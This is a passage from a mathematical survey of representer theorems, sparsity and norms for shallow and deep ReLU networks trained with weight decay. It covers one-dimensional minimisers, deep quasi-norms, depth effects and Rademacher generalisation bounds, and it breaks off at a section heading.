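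When a run has an odd number of points, three or more, the sparsest minimiser is not unique. For example, the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,7)$ have slope changes of 1, 1 and 2. A function with two neurons can fit them by starting with slope 0, passing through the middle point $(2,1)$ with any slope $u$ between 1 and 2, and ending with slope 4. Every such $u$ gives a minimiser with a total slope change of 4.

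### Penalising the biases as well

If weight decay includes the biases, a neuron costs $|v|\sqrt{w^2 + b^2}$, so a slope change $a$ at position $x$ costs $|a|\sqrt{1 + x^2}$, and Boursier and Flammarion prove that the penalty on a function is

$$\int \sqrt{1 + x^2}\;|f''(x)|\,dx.$$

The factor $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ is strictly convex, so merging two kinks of the same sign at their weighted average position now lowers the penalty. For the four points, the single neuron is the only minimiser, with a penalty of 3.61, compared with 3.62 for the parabola and 3.65 for the two-neuron network.

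Boursier and Flammarion show that the minimiser is unique for every data set. They first prove that it has at most one kink in each gap between neighbouring inputs, so its slopes at the data points determine the whole function. They then minimise over those slopes one point at a time.

They also prove that this minimiser has as few kinks as any fit, provided no run contains more than three points. With longer runs, the result can fail. For example, the inputs $-2.5, -1.5, \dots, 2.5$ with labels 0, 0, 0.1, 1.2, 3.3 and 5.5 give slope changes of 0.1, 1, 1 and 0.1. The only fit with two kinks merges each large slope change with its small neighbour, and its penalty is 2.56. Merging the two large changes and leaving the small ones alone gives three kinks but a lower penalty of 2.36.

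The solution also depends on where the origin is. For the five points above, the penalty selects $u \approx 1.87$. Shifting all inputs by $-2$, so that they are centred on zero, changes the answer to $u = \tfrac43$. Far from the origin, the factor $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ is almost a straight line, so the penalty barely favours merged kinks. Moving the four points 100 units to the right reduces the single neuron's advantage over the two-neuron network from 0.045 to about 0.0000002. The minimiser is still unique, but a difference this small would have almost no effect on a training algorithm.

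For classification, the condition on runs is unnecessary. The labels are $\pm1$ and a fit must satisfy $y_i f(x_i) \ge 1$, so a point well inside a stretch of equal labels only has to be on the correct side of the margin. Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, consider data whose labels switch at least three times, with the first two stretches at negative inputs and the last two at positive inputs. Without a bias penalty, the minimisers among finite networks pass exactly through the two points beside each switch. They bend only within the stretches between switches, upwards where the label is $-1$ and downwards where it is $+1$. There are usually infinitely many such minimisers. With a bias penalty, the minimiser is unique and bends once in each of those stretches, and no fit has fewer kinks.

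Drabik and colleagues also find that a small amount of regularisation does not give the same result as an exact minimum-norm fit. The logistic loss keeps falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident. If a training point lies between two bends of the same stretch, pushing the function further towards that point's label lowers the loss at no extra penalty. When the biases are unpenalised and $\lambda$ is small, all bends in a stretch must therefore lie between the same two neighbouring inputs. Most minimum-norm classifiers violate this condition, so they are not limits of regularised solutions as $\lambda$ tends to zero.

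### Powers below one

Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, leave the biases unpenalised for one-dimensional data and change the exponent. They minimise $\sum_k |v_k w_k|^p$ with $0 < p < 1$, which for a function with slope changes $c_1, \dots, c_K$ equals $\sum_k |c_k|^p$. Splitting a slope change into smaller parts now raises the penalty, as the four-point example shows:

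| Function | Neurons | Total slope change | Biases penalised | $p = \tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\rho(x-1.5)$ | 1 | 2 | 3.61 | 1.41 |
| $\rho(x-1)+\rho(x-2)$ | 2 | 2 | 3.65 | 2 |
| Parabola on $[1,2]$ | infinitely many | 2 | 3.62 | infinite |

The proof first shows that every minimiser for $p < 1$ also minimises the total slope change, so the theorem above fixes most of the function. Within a run of at least three points, the minimiser consists of straight pieces, one through each data point except the first and last. The slope of each piece lies between the slopes of the two connect-the-dots lines that meet at its data point. A run of $r$ points thus leaves $r - 2$ unknown slopes, each in its own interval, so the possible slopes form a box, which is a simple polytope (a bounded region with flat sides).

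The slope changes are differences of these unknowns and all have the same sign, so the sum of their $p$-th powers is a strictly concave function on the box. Every point of the box except a corner is the midpoint of some segment in the box, and a strictly concave function is smaller at one end of a segment than at its midpoint, so the minimum is at a corner. For the five points, the box is the interval $1 \le u \le 2$, and the penalty for $p = \tfrac12$ is $\sqrt{u} + \sqrt{4-u}$. This equals 2.73 at $u = 1$ and 2.83 at $u = 2$, so the minimiser has $u = 1$.

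A box has finitely many corners, so there are finitely many candidates across all values of $p$. Two candidates with different sets of slope-change sizes can tie for only finitely many $p$, so the minimiser is unique for almost every $p$ unless a symmetry in the data gives two candidates the same sizes. For example, if the last of the five points were $(4,6)$, the candidates $u = 1$ and $u = 2$ would both have slope changes of sizes 1 and 2, and they would tie for every $p$.

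As $p$ tends to zero, the contribution of each nonzero slope change approaches 1, so the penalty approaches the number of neurons. Below some threshold $p^*$ that depends on the data, the minimiser is therefore one of the sparsest fits. If no run has more than two points, this holds for every $p$ between 0 and 1. For these $p$, however, the problem over measures is no longer convex.

### Several outputs

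A network with several outputs behaves in nearly the opposite way. The penalty is the sum of the lengths of the neurons' output weight vectors, and the slope changes $a_i$ become vectors. Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, prove that the connect-the-dots function is always a minimiser. It is the only one unless two neighbouring slope changes $a_i$ and $a_{i+1}$ are both nonzero and point in exactly the same direction.

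With a single output, pointing in the same direction means having the same sign, which is common. With two or more outputs, pointing in the same direction has probability zero if the data come from a continuous distribution. The proof uses the triangle inequality $\|a + b\| \le \|a\| + \|b\|$, which is strict unless $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction.

Suppose the four-point network has a second output with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. The slope changes are $(1,1)$ at $x = 1$ and $(1,-1)$ at $x = 2$, and joining the data points with straight lines gives a penalty of $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$. If the first output used the single neuron $2\rho(x-1.5)$, the penalty would be at least $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$, which a network with three separate kinks attains. Adding an unrelated second task therefore removes the freedom in how the first is fitted and rules out its sparsest solution.

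A kernel method also connects the dots. Between $x_1$ and $x_N$, each output equals the least-norm function that fits its labels, with the norm given by the kernel $k(x,z) = 1 + \min(x,z) - x_1$. The kinks are at the training inputs whatever the labels are.

### What changes with more than one input

The arguments above depend on the order of the inputs, and points in the plane have no such order. Connecting the dots also has no reliable counterpart there. Linear interpolation on triangles with corners at the data points can give a function with infinite penalty, such as the pyramid from the previous section. Nakhleh and colleagues note that descriptions of multivariate minimisers exist only for very particular data sets.

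Penalising the biases still rules out infinitely wide minimisers. Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, prove that every minimiser is a finite network, for any number of inputs and without a skip connection. The certificate is now a function of the neuron,

$$\eta(w,b) = \sum_{i=1}^N p_i\,\rho(w^\top x_i - b), \qquad \|w\|^2 + b^2 = 1,$$

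and a minimiser can use only neurons at which $|\eta| = 1$, the largest value it may take. Among neurons that are active on the same training points, $\eta$ is linear in $(w,b)$, and a nonzero linear function reaches its maximum over a sphere at a single point. Each activation pattern therefore supplies at most one neuron.

The number of patterns grows like $N^d$, so this bound is far weaker than the representer theorem's bound of $N$ neurons, but it covers every minimiser. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) credits de Dios and Bruna (2020) with an earlier bound of this type. Uniqueness, which is automatic in one dimension with a free affine term, needs further assumptions. Del Grande and colleagues prove uniqueness if $|\eta|$ reaches 1 only at the solution's neurons and if those neurons' outputs on the training set are linearly independent.

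The kernel behaviour of networks with many outputs carries over only approximately. Let $v$ be a neuron's weight to one output and $C$ the length of its weight vector to all the others. The neuron's penalty is $\sqrt{C^2 + v^2}$, which is approximately $C + v^2/(2C)$ when $C$ is much larger than $|v|$. The penalty on each task is then roughly a sum of squares over a fixed set of neurons, which makes fitting that task a kernel problem. The other tasks largely determine the kernel.

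Nakhleh and Nowak extend the concavity argument to inputs of any dimension. Their penalty sums the $p$-th powers of the products of each neuron's output weight with each of its input weights and its bias. A neuron can be active on only finitely many subsets of the training inputs. Neurons that are active on the same subset and have output weights of the same sign can be merged without raising the penalty, which leaves finitely many unknowns. The constraints on these unknowns are linear, and once the unknowns are replaced by their absolute values, the problem is again to minimise a strictly concave function over a polytope.

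Every minimiser has at most $N$ active neurons, and when $p$ is below some threshold $p^*$, it has the fewest nonzero input weights and biases of any fit. A fit with the fewest nonzero parameters need not have the fewest neurons. The proof does not show that the minimiser is unique, or that it minimises the penalty for $p = 1$. Finding $p^*$ by the proof's method would require listing the corners of the polytope. For 100 inputs in 10 dimensions there can be about 35 trillion activation patterns, and the number of corners can grow exponentially. Whether anyone can compute or estimate $p^*$ efficiently is an open question.

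## Deep networks and their competing norms

In the shallow theory, the set of possible neurons is fixed in advance and only the output weights vary. The function is then linear in the unknown measure and the penalty is a norm, so its ball is convex and the extreme-point argument applies. In a network of depth 3, a neuron in the second hidden layer computes $\rho(g(x))$, where $g$ is itself a shallow network that must also be learned. Several such neurons can share first-layer neurons, and weight decay counts the weights into a shared neuron only once. The penalty therefore does not split into a separate term for each neuron in the last hidden layer, and its ball need not be convex.

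One can define a penalty for deep networks by adding up a shallow norm for each layer, by keeping weight decay and giving up convexity, or by listing all the functions $\rho(g)$ and giving up the sharing. Each choice leads to a representer theorem, but with a different penalty and different conclusions about what depth is good for.

### Composing shallow networks

Parhi and Nowak (2022), in *What Kinds of Functions Do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, study compositions $f = f^{(M)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. Each $f^{(\ell)}$ maps $\mathbb{R}^{d_{\ell-1}}$ to $\mathbb{R}^{d_\ell}$, and each of its components belongs to the native space of shallow ReLU networks. One has to choose the number of maps and the dimensions $d_\ell$ beforehand. The penalty is the sum of the norms of the maps, where the norm of a map is the sum over its components $g$ of

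$$\|g\| = \|g\|_{\mathcal R} + |g(0)| + \sum_k |g(e_k) - g(0)|,$$

and $e_k$ is the unit vector along the $k$-th axis.

The last two terms penalise the affine part of $g$, which the shallow theory leaves unpenalised. Without them, one could compute any function $f$ with a total penalty arbitrarily close to zero. One could first multiply the input by a large number $\gamma$, at no penalty, and then apply $f(\cdot/\gamma)$. Stretching $f$ horizontally by $\gamma$ in this way divides its Radon seminorm by $\gamma$.

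**Theorem.** For every nonnegative, lower semicontinuous loss and every $\lambda > 0$, the regularised problem has a solution in which each $f^{(\ell)}$ is a shallow ReLU network with a skip connection and at most $N d_\ell$ neurons.

**Proof.** A minimiser exists by weak-star compactness. Feed the training inputs through it, and let $z_{i,\ell}$ be the vector that the $\ell$-th map produces for example $i$. The loss stays the same if we replace $f^{(\ell)}$ with any other function that sends $z_{i,\ell-1}$ to $z_{i,\ell}$ for all $i$. So $f^{(\ell)}$ must have the least norm among such functions. Finding a function of least norm through $N$ points is a shallow problem, and for each of the $d_\ell$ components some solution uses at most $N$ neurons. ∎

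Parhi and Nowak's existence proof has a small gap. They show that the predictions depend continuously on each map separately, which doesn't imply continuity in all the maps together. The proof is easy to complete because a bound on the norms also bounds the slopes of the maps. Functions with bounded slopes that converge at every point converge uniformly on bounded sets, so their compositions converge too.

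Between two ReLU layers of the solution, the signal passes through only $d_\ell$ numbers, apart from the skip connections. With 100 examples and $d_\ell = 20$, a layer may have 2,000 neurons, but the weight matrix connecting it to the next ReLU layer has rank at most 20. Parhi and Nowak see this as theoretical support for skip connections and low-rank weight matrices, both of which practitioners use. The support for low rank is weak, though, because the rank bound $d_\ell$ is a dimension chosen in advance.

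The penalty also differs slightly from weight decay. A neuron with input weights $w_k$ and output weights $v_k$ contributes $\|v_k\|_1 \|w_k\|_2$, where $\|v_k\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. Rescaling turns this into $\tfrac12(\|v_k\|_1^2 + \|w_k\|_2^2)$, which equals weight decay only if each neuron feeds a single component.

### When the outputs share neurons

Shenouda, Parhi, Lee and Nowak (2024), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, measure the output weights by their Euclidean length instead. Each neuron then contributes $\|v_k\|_2\|w_k\|_2$, and rescaling the weights turns the sum of these contributions into a sum of squares. Ongie and Parhi give the resulting width bound as $N^2$, independent of $d_\ell$.

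A short argument shows where $N^2$ comes from. Let $\phi_k \in \mathbb{R}^N$ list the outputs of neuron $k$ on the training inputs. Together the neurons pass on the $N \times d_\ell$ matrix

$$Z = \sum_k \phi_k v_k^\top.$$

The rows of $Z$ span a space of dimension at most $N$, however large $d_\ell$ is. Projecting every $v_k$ onto that space leaves $Z$ unchanged and makes no $v_k$ longer. After projection, the matrices $\phi_k v_k^\top$ all lie in a space of dimension at most $N^2$, so at most $N^2$ of them, suitably reweighted, can produce $Z$ without raising the total penalty. Projection can increase $\|v_k\|_1$, so this step fails for that norm, which is why Parhi and Nowak's bound still depends on the dimension.

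However, the weight matrix between two ReLU layers is here a product $UV$, and the penalty applies to $U$ and $V$ separately. This is weight decay for a network with extra linear layers, whereas a standard network has a single matrix between ReLU layers and weight decay penalises its entries.

Two constructions build on reproducing kernels. According to *Vector-Valued Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Neural Networks and Operators*, Bartolucci and colleagues introduced a space of integrals over neurons whose measures take values in an arbitrary Banach space. In *Neural Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces and Representer Theorems for Deep Networks* (2024), Bartolucci and colleagues use reproducing kernel Banach spaces as the layers of a deep network. The penalty is the sum of the unsquared lengths of the neurons' weight vectors across the hidden layers, plus the sum of the absolute output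 weights. Accounts of their width bound conflict. Ongie and Parhi give it as order $N^L$, while *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) describes it as smaller than $N^{L-\ell}$ at hidden layer $\ell$.

Heeringa, Spek and Brune (2025) compose kernels instead of functions in *Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains*, and their networks need only $N$ neurons per layer. But as Nakhleh and Nowak point out, this bound concerns a space of dimension $N$, so it isn't directly comparable with bounds for infinite-dimensional problems. The norm that Heeringa, Spek and Brune use also has no known link to weight decay.

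A more general drawback of adding up layer norms is that the sum is a norm on the list of maps, and many lists can give the same function. The sum also does not scale in proportion to the function. In a composition of three maps without biases, doubling each map multiplies the output by 8 but the sum of the norms by only 2.

### Ordinary weight decay as a quasi-norm

Ongie and Parhi keep the standard architecture, fully connected and without skip connections, and the standard penalty

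$$C(\theta) = \frac1L \sum_{\ell=1}^L \|W_\ell\|_F^2,$$

where $\|W_\ell\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the $\ell$-th weight matrix. They leave the biases unpenalised. Let $R_L(f)$ be the resulting representation cost, extended to limits of finite networks.

Take a network of depth 3 and double all three weight matrices. To keep the folds in place, also multiply the biases of the three layers by 2, 4 and 8. The output is now 8 times as large, but the sum of squared weights is only 4 times as large. Since this works for every network, and in reverse, $R_3(8f) = 4R_3(f)$. In general,

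$$R_L(cf) = |c|^{2/L} R_L(f).$$

A norm would have to satisfy $\|8f\| = 8\|f\|$, but at depth 3, $R_3(8f) = 4R_3(f)$. Raising $R_3$ to the power $\tfrac32$ gives the required factor, because $4^{3/2} = 8$. At depth $L$ the required power is $L/2$, so we define $\|f\|_L = R_L(f)^{L/2}$.

The triangle inequality does not survive so well. Placing two networks side by side and adding their outputs gives $R_L(f + g) \le R_L(f) + R_L(g)$. After raising the costs to the power $L/2$, all that follows is

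$$\|f + g\|_L \le 2^{L/2 - 1}\left(\|f\|_L + \|g\|_L\right).$$

A quasi-seminorm scales like a seminorm but satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor. Here the factor is 1 at depth 2, about 1.41 at depth 3 and 16 at depth 10. The quasi-seminorm is zero for constant functions, so Ongie and Parhi also include the size of $f$ at one fixed point. They prove that the native space is complete under the resulting quasi-norm, which makes it a quasi-Banach space.

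### A ball that is not convex

The extra factor might merely reflect a crude estimate, but two simple functions from the plane to the plane show that it is real:

$$f_1(x) = (\rho(x_1),\, 0), \qquad f_2(x) = (0,\, \rho(x_2)).$$

The functions $(\rho(x_1), 0)$ and $(0, \rho(x_2))$ each have cost 1 at every depth. A network with one neuron per layer and weights of 1 achieves this cost, and no network has a lower one, because the slope of a function never exceeds $R_L(f)^{L/2}$. Their average is $(\tfrac12\rho(x_1), \tfrac12\rho(x_2))$. Each half has cost $(\tfrac12)^{2/L}$, so a network that computes the two halves side by side has cost $2^{1 - 2/L}$. This equals 1 at depth 2, about 1.26 at depth 3 and about 1.41 at depth 4.

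No cheaper network exists. Near any point where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positive, the matrix of first derivatives (the Jacobian) of the average is $\tfrac12$ times the identity. A finite ReLU network is linear near almost every point, and there its Jacobian is the product of its weight matrices with some rows set to zero. A known result on matrix factorisation says that writing a matrix $A$ as a product of $L$ factors costs at least

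$$\sum_i \sigma_i(A)^{2/L},$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i(A)$ are the factors by which $A$ stretches space along perpendicular directions. For $\tfrac12$ times the identity, this is $2 \cdot (\tfrac12)^{2/L} = 2^{1 - 2/L}$. So beyond depth 2, two functions in the unit ball have an average outside it. The factor $2^{L/2-1}$ in the triangle inequality is also the best possible for this pair.

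Limits of finite networks need a further step, because the Jacobians of a convergent sequence of functions may oscillate and fail to converge. Their $2 \times 2$ determinants behave better, since the averages of these over small regions do converge. Ongie and Parhi prove that

$$\sigma_1\sigma_2 \le \left(\frac{R_L(f)}{2}\right)^{L}$$

for the two largest singular values of the Jacobian at almost every point, which gives the same lower bound for the example. According to their acknowledgements, the language model ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro supplied the first proof that the ball is nonconvex. Another model, Claude Fable 5, suggested stating the inequality on singular values as a separate lemma.

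The result requires depth greater than 2, at least two inputs and two outputs, and a domain that contains a small ball. It excludes single-output networks, whose Jacobian has only one row and therefore at most one nonzero singular value. It leaves open whether some true norm agrees with the quasi-norm up to constant factors.

The exponent $2/L$ affects what weight decay favours. As $L$ grows, $\sigma^{2/L}$ approaches 1 for every nonzero $\sigma$, so the cost for linear networks approaches the rank, the number of nonzero singular values. Ongie and Parhi describe a similar result by Jacot for piecewise linear functions. At large depth, the cost of such a function lies between the largest rank of its Jacobian and its bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate variables through which the function can pass. On a bounded convex region, both ranks equal 1 for every nonconstant function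 with a single output, so in the limit a single neuron has the same cost as a zigzag with a thousand teeth.

### A minimiser of bounded width

Because the ball is nonconvex, the extreme-point argument doesn't apply to the whole network, but each layer still has its own convex problem. Ongie and Parhi prove the following.

**Theorem.** Let the training inputs be distinct and the loss coercive, lower semicontinuous and finite for at least one set of predictions. Then for every $L \ge 2$, some network of depth $L$ with at most $N^2$ neurons in each hidden layer solves the fitting problem with penalty $\lambda R_L(f)$. If all hidden widths are at least $N^2$, every global minimum of ordinary training with weight decay solves this problem over the whole native space.

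The width follows from applying the projection argument for shared neurons to one hidden layer, with $v_k$ as the weights from neuron $k$ to the next layer. The next layer receives the same values on the training set, and after rescaling, the squared weights on either side of the layer do not increase. The other weight matrices do not change, so we can treat the hidden layers one after another. With a single output, the last hidden layer needs only $N$ neurons.

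Among networks of bounded width, a minimiser exists because the penalty keeps the weights bounded. The unpenalised biases could still grow without bound, but this does not affect existence. If a hidden neuron is active on all the training data, one can lower a very large bias and adjust the next layer's bias to compensate.

Infinitely wide networks do no better than finite ones. If finite networks converge to $f$, their predictions at the $N$ inputs also converge, and a small network added in parallel can correct the remaining errors exactly. By the scaling rule, the penalty for this correction tends to zero with the errors.

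According to Ongie and Parhi, Jacot and colleagues had already found a width bound of $N(N+1)$, but only for the problem over finite networks. Including the limits matters for comparing depths. The native space at depth $L$ lies inside the one at depth $L+1$, and depth 3 adds functions such as the pyramid $\rho(1 - |x_1| - |x_2|)$. Depth 3 can represent every continuous piecewise linear function of up to 11 variables that has finitely many pieces. Nobody knows whether depth 4 adds any function to the native space, or whether some depth is enough for all Lipschitz functions.

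### Nested convex hulls

Nakhleh and Nowak want a true norm on the output function, so they build a convex ball at every depth. Let $\mathcal{B}_1$ be the set of affine functions $w^\top x + b$ on a compact region, with bounds on $w$ and $b$. For $L \ge 2$, let $\mathcal{B}_L$ contain all sums

$$\sum_k v_k\, \rho(g_k(x)), \qquad g_k \in \mathcal{B}_{L-1}, \qquad \sum_k |v_k| \le 1,$$

together with their uniform limits. The norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal{V}_L}$ is the smallest factor by which one must enlarge $\mathcal{B}_L$ for it to contain $f$.

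For ReLU networks, this is a deep version of the path norm. Each path from a first-layer neuron to the output contributes the product of the absolute weights along it, multiplied by the size of that neuron's input weights, and these contributions are added up over all paths. The norm of a function is the lowest total that networks computing it can achieve or approach in the limit. For example, the pyramid uses the four first-layer neurons $\rho(\pm x_1)$ and $\rho(\pm x_2)$ and the constant 1. Each of these five lies on one path with weights of size 1, so the norm at depth 3 is at most 5 when the bounds on $\|w\|$ and $|b|$ are 1.

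Every function in the space is an integral $\int \rho(g(x))\, d\mu(g)$ over functions $g$ in $\mathcal{B}_{L-1}$, which is a compact set. The shallow proof therefore applies, with the functions $g$ in place of the pairs $(w, b)$, and gives a minimiser that uses at most $N$ functions $g$. Only the values of each $g$ at the $N$ training inputs matter, so one can replace each $g$ with a combination of at most $N$ neurons from the layer below, and so on down to the first layer. The result is a network with at most $N^{L-\ell}$ neurons in hidden layer $\ell$. At depth 4 with 100 examples, the bounds for the three hidden layers are 1,000,000, 10,000 and 100, starting from the first.

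The bound grows so fast because the construction is a tree, in which every neuron has its own set of neurons in the layer below. Merging neurons does little to reduce the path norm, which counts a shared neuron once for every path through it. Penalising this norm favours few incoming weights per neuron, but doesn't favour removing whole neurons. Nakhleh and Nowak leave open whether a smaller width would be enough.

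The construction also covers activations for which $\sigma(st)$ is not a multiple of $\sigma(t)$, using all the rescaled versions $\sigma(st)/s$ as building blocks. For the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the resulting norm agrees with the ReLU norm up to a factor that grows no faster than $1.516^L$. The minimiser may then contain some neurons whose activation is a limit of these rescaled versions. For the GELU, the limit as $s$ grows is the ReLU.

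### In one dimension, depth adds at most a factor of 2

For functions on $[-1, 1]$, with $|w| \le 1$ and $|b| \le 1$ in the first layer, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that

$$\mathcal{B}_2 \subset \mathcal{B}_L \subset 2\mathcal{B}_2 \qquad \text{for every } L \ge 2.$$

A deep network thus lowers the norm of a function by at most half, whatever its depth.

The first inclusion holds because $\rho(\rho(g)) = \rho(g)$, so an extra layer can pass a neuron on unchanged. For the second, consider the line that $f$ follows at each end of the interval. Let $m_-$ be the larger of the absolute slope and the absolute intercept of the line at the left end, and $m_+$ the same for the right end. Define

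$$I(f) = m_- + m_+ + \int_{-1}^{1} |f''(x)|\,dx.$$

An affine function in $\mathcal{B}_1$ has $m_- = m_+ \le 1$ and no bends, so $I \le 2$.

Applying a ReLU never raises $I$. Suppose $f$ goes below zero with slope $-p$ and comes back up with slope $q$. While it is negative, its slope must change by at least $p + q$. The ReLU replaces this stretch with zero and creates two kinks, of sizes $p$ and $q$, so the total does not increase. If $f$ is still negative at the end of the interval, the ReLU creates one kink of size $p$ but removes the end term and all the bending after the crossing, which together amount to at least $p$.

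Sums with $\sum_k|v_k| \le 1$ do not raise the bound either, so every finite network in $\mathcal{B}_L$ has $I \le 2$. Finally, $\|f\|_{\mathcal{V}_2} \le I(f)$. A shallow network can produce the line at the left end with norm $m_-$ and then add one neuron for each kink. Limits of finite networks cause no trouble, because $2\mathcal{B}_2$ is closed. ∎

The factor 2 is the best possible. The function $f(x) = 0.1\rho(x + \tfrac12) - 0.9\rho(x - \tfrac12)$ has norm at most 1 at depth 2. It rises to 0.1 at $x = \tfrac12$, then falls with slope $-0.8$ and crosses zero at $x = 0.625$. Applying a ReLU to $f$ adds a third kink, of size 0.8, so the shallow norm becomes at least 1.8. Replacing 0.1 and 0.9 with $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$ and letting $\alpha$ tend to 0 brings this bound arbitrarily close to 2. Depth 3 therefore enlarges the unit ball, but Nakhleh and Nowak conjecture that in one dimension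 greater depth enlarges it no further.

With several inputs, the theorem applies along every line, because a deep network restricted to a line is a deep network in one variable. On the unit ball of $\mathbb{R}^d$, with first-layer weights of length at most 1, the slope of every function in $\mathcal{B}_L$ changes by at most 2 in total along each line through the origin. The height of a wave with $n$ full periods on such a line must therefore shrink like $1/n^2$, at any depth. But depth still adds new functions when there are several inputs, such as the pyramid.

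### What depth buys under each penalty

Researchers often illustrate the benefits of depth with rapidly oscillating functions. The standard example, Telgarsky's sawtooth, comes from repeatedly applying the tent function $T$, which rises from 0 to 1 on $[0, \tfrac12]$, falls back to 0 on $[\tfrac12, 1]$ and is zero elsewhere. Each further application doubles the number of teeth, so 10 applications produce 512 teeth, with slopes of $\pm 1024$ and 1,023 kinks between 0 and 1.

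A network of depth 11 with two neurons per hidden layer computes this sawtooth on $[-1, 1]$, because $T(x) = 2\rho(x) - 4\rho(x - \tfrac12)$ for $x \le 1$. Its squared weights add up to $2 + 9 \cdot 40 + 20 = 382$, compared with at least 4.2 million in a shallow network. Depth therefore makes the weight decay penalty much smaller, and doubling the number of teeth again adds only 40 to the deep network's sum. But the slope of the sawtooth changes by about 2.1 million in total, so by the saturation theorem its norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal{V}_L}$ is more than a million at every depth.

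The scaling example explains the difference. Doubling every layer's weights at depth 3 multiplies the output and the path norm by 8, but the sum of squares by only 4. At depth 11, it multiplies the output by 2,048 and the sum of squares still by 4. The sawtooth needs this kind of amplification because each application of $T$ has to stretch the previous output back to full height before folding it again. Nakhleh and Nowak show that without it, composing $aT$ with itself, for any positive $a \le \tfrac12$, never creates a second tooth. The composition lowers the tent, or leaves it unchanged when $a = \tfrac12$.

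There is no contradiction between the two theories, and an inequality connects them. For a single output and suitably normalised first-layer weights, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that

$$\|f\|_{\mathcal{V}_L} \le \left(\frac{S}{L}\right)^{L/2},$$

where $S$ is the sum of squared weights, including the first-layer biases. The exponent is the same $L/2$ that turns the weight decay cost into a quasi-norm. Judged by the quasi-norm instead of the sum of squares, the sawtooth is expensive for a deep network too.

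Nakhleh and Nowak go too far, though, when they also attribute known separations between depths 2 and 3 to amplification. They cite *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024), in which Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues study functions of $d$ variables that need exponentially many neurons at depth 2 but only polynomially many at depth 3. The sum of squared weights is likewise exponential in $d$ at depth 2 and polynomial at depth 3. But the exponent in the inequality is only $\tfrac32$ at depth 3, and a polynomial raised to that power is still bounded by a polynomial. These functions therefore have exponential norm at depth 2 and polynomial norm at depth 3 in Nakhleh and Nowak's own spaces, so amplification doesn't explain this separation, though it does explain those in which the depth grows, as for the sawtooth.

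$R_L$ is the relevant quantity for networks trained with weight decay. Training adds $\lambda$ times the sum of squares to the loss, without raising it to any power, so deep networks can produce steep functions at a low penalty. The norm of Nakhleh and Nowak is more useful for separating the effect of repeated nonlinearity from that of multiplying many weights, and for guarantees that hold at any depth. With first-layer weights of length at most 1, a function with $\|f\|_{\mathcal{V}_L} \le 2$ has slope at most 2 however deep the network is. A weight decay penalty of 2 at depth 20 allows a slope of $2^{10} = 1024$, which a single chain of neurons with weights $\sqrt2$ attains. Controlling the slope at every depth would require training with the path norm as the penalty.

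## How well the minimisers predict

A network with one neuron per training example has about $N(d+1)$ free parameters for $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and with large enough weights it can fit any labels, including random ones. The representer theorem alone is therefore no reason to expect good predictions on new data. Showing that the minimisers predict well takes a separate argument, which uses the norm of the function rather than the number of neurons.

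### A bound that ignores the width

Suppose no function of norm at most $B$ can match random labels well. Then if one of them fits the actual labels, it has probably found a real pattern. Rademacher complexity makes this precise by measuring how closely the functions in a class $\mathcal{F}$ can follow random signs $\xi_i = \pm 1$:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F}) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \xi_i f(x_i)\right].$$

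A class with a single function has complexity 0, and a class that can reproduce every pattern of signs exactly has complexity at least 2.

Take a classification problem with labels $\pm1$ and a loss $\ell(y f(x))$ with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 1. A standard theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \text{average training loss} + \mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F}) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

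Parhi and Nowak bound the Rademacher complexity of shallow ReLU networks with path norm at most $B$ by $2BC/\sqrt N$, plus a term for the affine part, when every input has length at most $C/2$. The bound holds for networks of any width.

To derive the bound, rescale the neurons so that every $\|w_k\| = 1$. As before, the biases then need not exceed $C/2$ in size. The network's match with the random signs is

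$$\sum_k v_k \sum_i \xi_i\, \rho(w_k^\top x_i - b_k), \qquad \sum_k |v_k| \le B.$$

This is at most $B$ times the best match any single neuron achieves, so spreading the weight over more neurons does not help, and the bound does not depend on the width.

For a single neuron, a contraction lemma allows us to remove the ReLU. Since the ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, the expected supremum is at least as large without it:

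$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{w,b} \sum_i \xi_i\,\rho(w^\top x_i - b) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_i \xi_i x_i\Big\| + \frac C2\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\sum_i \xi_i\Big| \;\le\; C\sqrt N.$$

The last step holds because random signs mostly cancel, so a sum of $N$ randomly signed vectors of length at most $C/2$ has a typical length of at most $\tfrac C2\sqrt N$. Multiplying by $2B/N$ gives $2BC/\sqrt N$.

This calculation covers output weights of one sign. If both signs are allowed, we need the supremum of the absolute value, which can be up to twice as large, so the argument guarantees only $4BC/\sqrt N$. Parhi and Nowak's proof omits this factor of two.

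The affine part needs its own limit because the seminorm does not restrict it, and the class of all affine functions has infinite Rademacher complexity. If the slope vector has length at most $A$ and the constant is at most $A'$, the extra term is $(AC + 2A')/\sqrt N$. This term disappears for networks without a skip connection.

### What the bound can tell

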